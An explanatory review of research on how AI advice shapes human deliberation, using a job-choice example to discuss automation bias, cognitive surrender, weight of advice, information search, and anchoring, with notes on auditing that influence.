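# How AI assistance changes human deliberation and decision-making, and how to audit that influence

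## What happens when a person deliberates, and where does AI assistance enter?

A person deliberates, alone or with others, by framing a question, gathering information, weighing options and settling on a judgment. AI assistance is any output of an AI system that reaches the person during this process, whether a prediction, a recommendation, an explanation, a draft, a conversation, or an action the system has already completed on the person's behalf. Doctors get it from risk scores on hospital screens, and anyone with a phone can get it from a chatbot. Research on how AI assistance alters deliberation draws on cognitive psychology, human-factors studies of pilots and plant operators, and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software.

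In much of that research, an AI system makes a recommendation, a person accepts or rejects it, and the researchers count how often people accept good and bad advice. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that this leaves out many of the ways AI information can influence a person's thinking. They treat an AI display as a collection of separate cues, such as a risk score, a list of what is unusual about the case, a count of what other clinicians did, or a treatment plan. They asked 25 physicians at the start of independent practice to think aloud while planning treatment for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), with different cues on the screen for different patients. Cues other than recommendations often influenced the physicians.

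### The steps of a decision

Researchers do not agree on the steps in a decision. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses only two stages, in which people search until they feel ready and then choose. Medical teaching often uses a longer scheme, in which the doctor forms a few hypotheses and gathers information to confirm or exclude them. In another account, experienced people recognise a pattern and try out one plan at a time, without comparing options. The physicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues observed moved back and forth between assessment and planning.

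To trace an AI's influence, it helps to divide deliberation more finely into framing the question, generating options, searching for information, weighing, deciding whether one knows enough, committing, and justifying the choice. AI can influence any of these activities. People skip some and return to others, so the order is not fixed.

Suppose Ruth, an accountant, has two job offers. A hospital in her town offers £48,000 and a good pension. A software firm two hours away offers £60,000, partly in shares. Both want an answer by Friday.

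Before Ruth can compare her options, she has to decide what they are. She could see the choice as one between two salaries, two places to live, or a safe career and a risky one. If she talks it over with a chatbot, its first question ("What matters most to you in a job?") already influences how she frames the choice. In the sepsis study, one display flagged a patient's history of heart-valve disease, although her latest scan showed no such disease. Taken at face value, the flag was a reason to give less fluid, but it led four of the five physicians who saw it to spend extra time sorting out the contradiction and conclude that the patient could tolerate more. None of the six physicians who had no AI for this patient gave her more than a litre.

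AI assistance can also change which options a person considers. Ruth has two until a chatbot suggests a third, asking the hospital for a four-day week. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams making creative decisions, sorted the teams' requests to an AI assistant by type. In the first stage of its early-search condition, 55.1% of 448 requests were for new options and 27.0% were for help developing an existing one. Only 4.5% were for help comparing options or picking one. A researcher who looked only at recommendations would have missed nearly all of these requests.

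Merely showing someone an option can matter a good deal. For one sepsis patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those 12 did. Of the six physicians without AI, one considered them. These numbers are small, and the displays differed in other ways.

When Ruth searches for information, an AI can predict her pay in five years at each employer and summarise what former staff have written about the firm. The order of advice and search matters, because a person who gets the advice first may then look for less information, or for different information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models this sequence mathematically.

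The familiar AI recommender enters when a person weighs the options. A careers site, for example, might rank the software firm first. An explainer adds reasons, such as faster promotion and higher pay. But an AI can also shape the weighing without recommending anything, for instance by setting out the offers in a table. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes this role as organising alternatives and comparing them on criteria that the user has defined. Its example is a university IT department whose staff said that a decision-support system made their work more efficient, though the survey acknowledges that this is self-reported. But if the chatbot chose the rows in Ruth's table and left out "distance from her parents", she may leave it out of the weighing too.

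At some point Ruth must judge whether she knows enough. She had meant to phone a former employee of the software firm, but a fluent summary of the company's culture can make the call seem unnecessary. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, isolated this judgment by asking participants hard questions about visual details in films, which they could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, with 314 participants, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult an AI. The researchers had picked questions that their chosen model almost always got wrong, so sensible trust in a reliable source cannot explain the drop. For the same reason, the result does not show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, and some stronger models got most of the questions right.

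Committing is the step people are most inclined to think of as their own, though some try to hand it over. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, has a category called "Defer Important Decisions". In one of its prompts, a data analyst who earns $87,000 a year and has a place on an overseas graduate programme is burnt out from overthinking and begs the assistant to make the choice. An acting agent, meaning software that can send messages and fill in forms, could also carry out a choice. It could accept one of Ruth's offers and decline the other while she is away.

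Finally, Ruth has to explain her decision to the employer she turns down and probably to her family. An AI drafter can write the letter, and it may include better reasons than the ones she had, which she may later remember as her own. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found a somewhat similar memory error in pilots who flew simulated flights in automated cockpits. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. Anyone who wants to know how an AI affected a decision should therefore be careful about relying only on the person's own account.

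### Intuitive and deliberative thinking

Psychologists often explain these steps with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful, deliberative thinking (System 2). In a common version, System 2 intervenes when an intuition meets conflict or doubt. Ruth's initial liking for the hospital would be System 1, and her spreadsheet System 2. The theory is useful shorthand, but psychologists dispute it. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend it, list the criticisms: there are too many versions, the definitions are vague, the features attributed to each system do not reliably occur together, and a single process could explain the same data.

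Later evidence casts further doubt on the idea that careful answers come only from slow thinking. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* recounts that when people give a quick answer and then get time to reconsider, most of those who end with the analytical answer had already given it the first time. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls critical assumptions of the popular models poorly conceived, including what he terms exclusivity, the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers that the other cannot. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, gave 249 people 250 inference problems and 16 choices between risks. People who scored higher on a test of reflectiveness chose more rationally, yet the same process model best fitted the choices of both reflective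 and unreflective people. The study used problems without misleading cues, so it does not settle what happens when a first intuition is misleading.

Slow thinking also doesn't always correct fast thinking. *The Dual Process model* describes a revised theory in which a person who fails to override a strong intuition may spend the remaining effort justifying it. Ruth could spend an hour with a chatbot just collecting arguments for the job she already wanted. The length of a conversation with an AI is therefore weak evidence of how much the person reconsidered.

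### Automation bias, cognitive offloading and calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The idea came out of research on cockpits and control rooms. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not announce it. Ruth would make one if a contract-checking tool passed over a clause barring her from working for competitors and she never read the clause. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or against other evidence in front of them. Ruth would make this error if the tool wrongly warned her that the hospital's contract has no sick pay and she turned the job down without checking the contract on her desk.

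In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for handling them. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Still, students with the aid did better over the whole task, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

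Warning people helps only in part. In a second experiment, Skitka found that students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The warning did not reduce omission errors, and neither did adding a second crew member. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

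Cognitive offloading is handing a defined mental task to an external tool while keeping charge of the judgment. It is ordinary and mostly harmless. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it broadly enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Ruth offloads when she uses a calculator to work out her pay after tax. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts offloading with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. A person can do either with the same tool, even when asking the same question.

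Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about seventy right. In one of their film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their answers. When nothing was at stake, people without AI reported average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% right, which is close to perfect calibration if the ratings are read as percentages. People with access to wrong AI advice reported 75.9 and got 10% right. Their loss of calibration is a separate harm from their wrong answers, because a person who knows that she is guessing can still go and check.

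### Three questions about influence

People arguing about AI advice often confuse three questions: whether the decision changed, whether the reasoning behind it changed, and whether the change was for the better. Evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

AI can influence how a person deliberates without changing what they decide, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same choice. Suppose Ruth is choosing between jobs at a hospital and a software firm. On Monday she leans towards the hospital because she wants to stay near her parents. On Tuesday a chatbot tells her that the hospital pension is worth £9,000 a year. On Friday she accepts the hospital job, as she would have done anyway, but now mainly for the pension. She also feels surer than before, and she never made the telephone call. If the £9,000 figure is wrong, she has made the same choice for a bad reason.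 If the software firm then raises its offer by £10,000, she may accept it, whereas she would have refused when her main reason was staying near her parents.

Sivaraman and colleagues saw the same pattern in the physicians and called it confirmation. One physician who had decided against giving fluids noticed that most other clinicians had done the same, and said that this gave "a little reassurance". The physician kept the same plan but became more confident in it. In many other cases physicians agreed with a cue but denied that it had influenced them, and the researchers left those cases out of the count. Some of the denials were no doubt correct, but the pilots' false memories are a reason not to treat a denial as proof that the cue had no influence.

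Influence can be even harder to see when a person rejects the advice. One physician disagreed with an AI display that favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure. While arguing against it, the physician thought of a possible diagnosis, a form of kidney failure that accompanies liver disease, and that diagnosis supported giving the drugs at once. A tally of accepted and rejected advice would count this as a case in which the AI had no effect. The decision may well have been the same without the AI, but some of the physician's reasoning was a response to the display.

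Judging whether a change was for the better is harder still, because it requires a standard. When a task has right answers, the standard can be accuracy, but the verdict still depends on which events are counted. Skitka's monitoring aid improved performance over 100 events but badly damaged it on six of them. In sepsis care, some treatments do lead to fewer deaths, but a physician often cannot know at the time which ones. So the diuretics result shows that the displays changed decisions, but not whether patients would have benefited. Ruth will never find out how the other job would have gone. For choices like hers, an auditor may have to examine how she reached the decision, including whether she kept control over how she formed her beliefs, which philosophers discuss as epistemic autonomy.

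### What an influence audit is

An influence audit is a structured, repeatable test of whether and how AI assistance changed human deliberation. It needs a comparison, because identifying what the AI changed requires some idea of what people do without it. It also needs a record of the deliberation itself, because a person's reasons and confidence can change even when their final choice stays the same. Before the test, the auditor has to state the standard for judging influence as good or bad.

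The sepsis study does something close to this, though it doesn't use the name. Every physician worked through the same four patients, three with an AI display and one without. The researchers split the physicians' spoken reasoning into 544 coded entries, and at least two people coded each transcript. They did not score the treatment decisions against a standard, so the results describe the AI's influence without showing whether it made the decisions better or worse.

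Ruth's own decision would be very hard to audit because she cannot make it twice, once with the chatbot and once without. An auditor could instead present her two offers to several hundred people and let a random half of them consult an assistant, which would give some of them a false pension figure to see who checks it. The auditor would log which documents people opened and ask them how sure they felt. Before anyone took part, the auditor would write down a standard, which might be that people with the assistant should catch a false figure at least as often as people who read the same figure in an ordinary brochure.

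## Do people weigh AI advice or simply adopt it?

Psychologists usually measure the pull of advice with a judge-advisor experiment. A person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. The design began with human advisers, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who hear from several AI systems, describes it as a classic that AI researchers have widely adopted. When the estimates are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

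weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth, the accountant with two job offers, guesses that commuting to the software firm would cost £100 a week. A chatbot estimates £160, and she revises her guess to £130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5. She would score 0 if she ignored the chatbot and 1 if she adopted its figure.

A group average of 0.5 on this measure could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the people copied it and the other half ignored it. A score of 1 is ambiguous too, because Ruth might copy the £160 without thinking, or she might look up the fares and find that the chatbot was right.

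A high weight doesn't necessarily mean Ruth is credulous either. If she and her adviser are equally accurate, and their errors are unbiased and independent, she does best by averaging the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If their accuracy differs, the best weight is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size of her errors and a is the typical size of the adviser's. If the adviser's errors are half as large as hers, the best weight is 0.8.

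With human advisers, people tend to stay closer to their own first estimate than the adviser's accuracy warrants, a habit known as egocentric discounting. But they rely more on advisers who have been accurate before, and sometimes notice a bad adviser even when nobody tells them the right answers, according to the research review in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

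People can weigh AI advice against their own judgment instead of simply adopting it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that participants in a 69-person forecasting task gave one AI adviser an average weight of 0.38. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, they kept, on average, about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

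Before chatbots, two well-known sets of experiments seemed to conflict on whether people trust machines too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it was the better forecaster, and called this "algorithm aversion." Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described "algorithm appreciation," in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

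The two findings are compatible because they concern people in different situations. Shaw and Nave summarise that people who have watched an algorithm err are averse to it, while people doing structured tasks often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. On this view, someone could appreciate an algorithm at first and become averse to it later.

Jones and colleagues found roughly that pattern with chatbots. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of right answers persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for an AI with a record of wrong answers. Reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when people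 saw evidence that the AI was wrong.

Without that feedback, people did not learn to tell the helpful AI from the one that was always wrong. The helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the other 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. In another experiment, with feedback, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. So aversion seems to depend on seeing the errors, and many people who ask a chatbot for advice never see them. Ruth will not find out whether the chatbot's five-year salary forecast was right until long after she has chosen.

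### Tri-System Theory and the surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave's January 2026 preprint makes the best-known case for the view that people often just adopt AI answers. They propose a "Tri-System Theory", which adds a System 3 to the two systems of dual-process theory. System 3 is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. The theory treats offloading and surrender as two ways of using System 3. It also adds "autopilot", in which the person takes the AI's answer without even the brief intuition that comes before surrender.

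If people surrender their judgment to an AI, their accuracy should rise and fall with the AI's. Shaw and Nave tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

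Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could use the chatbot, and they got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. They opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and it did not fall reliably among those who happened to get more faulty answers.

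Study 2 tested time pressure by giving some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, accuracy was 32.6% with the timer and 46.9% without it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the timer got 71.3% right when the chatbot was accurate, but only 12.1% when it was faulty. An accurate AI made up for the lack of time, though these people chose to use it and may have differed from other participants. Among people who opened the chat in this study, the timer did not increase how often they followed wrong answers (72.3% with the timer, 74.6% without). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies and used a different classification, they found more surrender under time pressure, but the estimate was very imprecise.

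In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, so the study can't show which helped. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback matters a good deal.

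In Study 1, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following its wrong answers. A person one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the odds. Shaw and Nave measured these traits after the puzzles and did not manipulate them, so the results don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them more careful.

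### How much of this is surrender?

The strong reading of these results is that people stop thinking when an AI is available, and that this is dangerous. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, wrote that the danger was "deference to AI" rather than AI itself.

But deference did not lower accuracy overall. In Study 1 the chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles, and people with access to it still got about 51% right (the midpoint of 71.0 and 31.5), compared with 45.8% for people working alone. One can also work out how good the AI must be for access to pay. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, and people behave as they did in the study, access pays when:

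71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

This holds when p is above about 0.36, so someone who expects a chatbot to be right more than 36% of the time on puzzles like these would do better with access to it, even if they followed its errors as often as the participants did. The same calculation for Study 3 gives different thresholds.

| Shaw and Nave's participants | Right without AI | Right when AI is accurate | Right when AI is faulty | AI accuracy needed to break even |
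|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The Study 3 thresholds are rougher because each participant did only one puzzle without AI, but they still show that the better people do on their own, the more accurate the AI has to be to help. People with pay and feedback did about as well with a chatbot that was wrong half the time (63.3%) as without it (64.2%). The thresholds also rest on a strong assumption, that people behave the same way however accurate the AI is. People might check less if the AI were nearly always right, which would make its rare errors more damaging.

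The 79.8% figure also overstates how often the chatbot changed an answer. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was faulty. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on the puzzles where people opened it. So of every 100 times someone consulted the faulty chatbot, about 80 ended with its wrong answer, but the person would otherwise have got the puzzle right in only about 27 of them.

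When people consulted a faulty chatbot, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and correctly overriding it as offloading. By this count, 73.2% of such trials across the three studies were surrender. But a person who works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing has made a mistake without surrendering, and this count doesn't distinguish that person from someone who copied the answer. The results also don't require a third cognitive system, because the older idea of automation bias would also predict that people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's. Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias, a general dependence in which the person stops deliberating, but final answers alone can't establish that deliberation stopped.

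Some of the surrender reading still holds, because Study 3 showed that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones better than they ordinarily did. Without pay or feedback, they followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones (80.0% versus 87.6%). With pay and feedback, they followed 57.7% of wrong answers and 92.2% of right ones. A good part of the ordinary following was therefore avoidable, at least for people with a reason to check and a way to learn from their mistakes. Shaw and Nave themselves take a milder position than Wharton's summary does, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal.

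No other team appears to have published a direct replication or a detailed critique of the three studies, and the puzzles test only one kind of reasoning. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" answers to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Results from related experiments are mixed. Jones and colleagues found similar credulity on other questions when people got no feedback. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications, so they must have looked at the reasons.

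### Agreeing with the decision and agreeing with the reasons

If people cared only about an AI's verdict, they should prefer an adviser that recommends what they already favour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers used a questionnaire about each person's values to work out which option those values favoured, then showed the person three AI advisers. One recommended the favoured option for reasons that fitted the person's values, one recommended it for other reasons, and one recommended the opposite option for reasons that fitted the person's values.

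Ruth wants to stay near her parents. The first adviser might tell her to take the hospital job so that she can see them every week. The second might recommend the same job because the hospital's name would look good on her CV. The third might recommend the software job because the extra money could pay for her parents' care.

When participants chose whom they would ask about such a dilemma, they picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option 40% of the time. They picked the one that agreed on both the decision and the reasons 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only on the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative based on what they care about. Using advice this way would be a form of weighing it, but the study did not measure whether anyone reconsidered. The researchers also inferred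 each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some may have favoured the other one.

The preference faded when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. People also refused to use any of the advisers more often as the AI's role grew, in 12% of choices when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message to a friend, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks used the same six situations, so the comparison between them is fairly clean, but the drafting tasks were different. All these choices were hypothetical. They show that people who are happy to ask an AI may still not want it to decide, but they don't show how people treat its advice once they have it.

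### Following personal advice in everyday life

Puzzles have right answers, and people can usually drop them without consequence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied advice about people's own lives. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

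It is easy to read too much into that figure, because 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice, mostly about hobbies. The trial had no group that got advice from a person or got no advice, so we can't tell how many people would have done the same thing anyway. If a chatbot told Ruth to discuss the offers with her parents, and she was already going to see them on Sunday, she could truthfully say she had followed its advice. People may also misremember what they did, or say what they think the researchers want to hear.

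Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people did not seem to become more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated rating classed as high-stakes, and 62% did so when they had described their problem as very severe. These are correlations, since the researchers could not assign people serious problems. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user had a small causal effect, raising the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

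Reviewers in the UK trial judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching participants. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) concluded that leading language models gave better well-being advice than crowdsourced human answers did. But the trial participants who discussed personal problems had no better well-being at follow-up than those who chatted about hobbies. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains, but this was just as true in the hobby group. The most likely explanation is that people who act on suggestions tend to feel better, or to say they do, whatever the suggestions are about.

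People can also prefer one source of advice to another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to an AI, talked to another person or got no advice, and then decided how much to donate. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but final donations did not differ between the three groups.

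## How does AI advice change what people look up, how they weigh it and how sure they feel?

### Looking things up

AI advice can change a decision before the person weighs anything, by changing whether they look for more information. Suppose the hospital lets Ruth choose between two pension schemes. One would suit her better, but at first she thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Picking the right scheme is worth 1 to her, and picking the wrong one is worth 0. She could find out for certain which is right by reading the scheme rules, but that would take an evening, which she values at 0.3.

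Without AI, Ruth can expect 0.5 from guessing and 0.7 from reading the rules (1 − 0.3), so she reads them and always chooses correctly. Suppose a chatbot that is right 80% of the time on such questions recommends one of the schemes. Following it without reading the rules is worth 0.8, while reading them is still worth 0.7, so Ruth follows the chatbot. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, but she is better off because she doesn't spend her evening reading.

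Checking less is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Ruth isn't lazy or gullible in this example, and she knows exactly how often the chatbot is wrong. She gets fewer right answers with the chatbot, but it helps her overall once her time is counted too.

Better advice can make her less accurate. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability a, and the effort of checking offsets a fraction c of the benefit of a right answer. She stops checking when a > 1 − c. If c is 0.3, she would still read the rules and always be right with a chatbot that was right 69% of the time. With one that was right 71% of the time, she would stop reading, and her accuracy would drop to 71%. Her accuracy would then rise as the chatbot improved further.

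*Does AI Help or Harm?* (September 2026) models a person who receives advice, revises their beliefs according to the laws of probability, and then chooses how much more to find out. The model uses rational inattention, a theory in which people gather information only when it is worth the time and effort. It measures the quality of the final decision separately from the person's overall benefit, which is calculated after subtracting the time and effort spent finding things out.

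Ruth's accuracy on her pension choice fell because her check was all or nothing and took a fixed amount of effort. In the paper's model, people can gather any amount of information, and the effort depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The paper proves that under these conditions advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possibilities. Suppose Ruth could also read as much or as little as she liked, with effort proportional to the uncertainty removed. If uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, a standard measure, and going from 50:50 to certainty still takes an effort of 0.3, she would read until she was about 91% sure. This would be true whether or not the chatbot had already made her 80% sure, so the advice would save her some reading without changing her accuracy.

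When there are three possibilities, advice can make decisions worse even within the model. In the paper's example, a doctor decides whom to treat. Of every 100 patients, 10 are severely ill and gain 3 from treatment, 30 have a milder condition and gain 1, and 60 have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Without AI, the doctor runs tests. The paper's figures imply that she then treats about 86% of the severely ill, 44% of the milder cases and 1% of the people it harms, for an average benefit of 0.364 per patient.

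Now an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients and stops testing the others, because finding the milder cases among them is no longer worth the effort. The average benefit falls to 0.300, but the doctor's own score, which subtracts the effort of testing, rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

Checking less may be reasonable for the person deciding but bad for the people the decision affects. Ruth saved herself an evening and bore the risk of a worse pension herself, but when the doctor saves effort, patients with milder conditions go untreated.

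The same paper shows that advice can also do harm by being easy to understand, since someone who grasps it quickly may have less reason to look further. These are mathematical results about people who know how reliable the AI is, but Jones and colleagues found that real people often don't.

Evidence on what people look up is mixed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, cite research in which people who saw AI summaries were less likely to click on the links that followed. However, *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI assistance led people to put in more mental effort.

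### Weighing advice against what only the person knows

When Ruth visited the software firm, her future manager was rude to the receptionist. The chatbot's advice doesn't take this into account, so if it recommends the software job, she should discount the recommendation to the extent that the rudeness matters to her.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people do this, and whether seeing the AI's reasoning helps. The 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw each candidate's ratings for education and experience, predicted whether the candidate should be hired, saw an AI's recommendation, and predicted again. They had ten past hiring decisions to learn from and earned 7.5 cents for each correct prediction.

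After 20 candidates, participants also began to see a rating for "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. This rating counted more than either of the others, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have it. They designed the task so that the AI would do better than people without this rating and worse than people with it. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations, while others also saw a short or long explanation of its reasoning.

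| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when both had the same ratings | Agreed with the AI when only they knew the fit rating | Gain in accuracy from the fit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did. But the people who saw reasoning stayed closer to the AI's advice, even though that reasoning could not include any information about the rating the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that people treated the presence of reasoning as a sign that the AI was right.

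"Crowds out" is a strong phrase for these results, because people who saw the long reasoning still gained more than four-fifths as much as the other group. The gain is also an imperfect measure of lost knowledge, because seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, and a higher starting point makes the gain smaller. The four-point difference in agreement in the second half is more direct evidence that the reasoning made people defer too much.

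People with more expertise may respond to AI advice in ways that a measure of agreement misses. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians difficult cases on which an AI often gave poor advice. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation.

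When the AI's recommendation was poor, these physicians often chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance one with the same drugs but a different amount of fluid, rather than accepting or ignoring the advice. In these cases, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

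The bad advice still seems to have influenced some of the physicians' decisions. They chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians working without it, and the increase was not clearly larger when the recommendation was good. Physicians without AI made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from 56.3%. However, the results do show that an AI can be wrong and still prompt someone to find a better plan.

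### Seeing the advice first

Chen and colleagues had participants make predictions before seeing any advice, to rule out anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency for the first piece of information a person sees to pull their later judgments towards it. If Ruth reads that the software firm is "a great place to work" before she reads any reviews by former staff, she may read the reviews with that verdict in mind.

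Wang and colleagues tested this with AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and some bin bags for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after seeing the seller's page, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing whichever they had missed. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, and paired them with positive or negative reviews.

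The researchers' estimates imply that an AI summary shifted people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews, but by only 0.39 when it came after. Most of this effect came from negative summaries. When the summary came first, a negative one moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3, perhaps partly because the seller's page had already given people a good impression.

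Some of the drop could be sensible, because a summary that repeats what someone has just read gives them little reason to change their mind. But reviews had about as much influence when read second as when read first, so repetition can't explain the whole drop. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summary had sometimes influenced them more, so asking them which source mattered would have underestimated the AI's influence.

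Researchers sometimes use "anchoring" for behaviour that need not be a bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI's estimate. In their second estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and more weight under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but giving advice about half the weight can be sensible, and the experts were more accurate overall with the AI.

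Experts sometimes got an estimate right alone and then changed it because of faulty AI advice. This happened at a rate of about 7% and is better evidence of harm. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident during the assisted round relied on it more. The experiment can't show whether the order of advice matters, because every expert did the two rounds in the same order.

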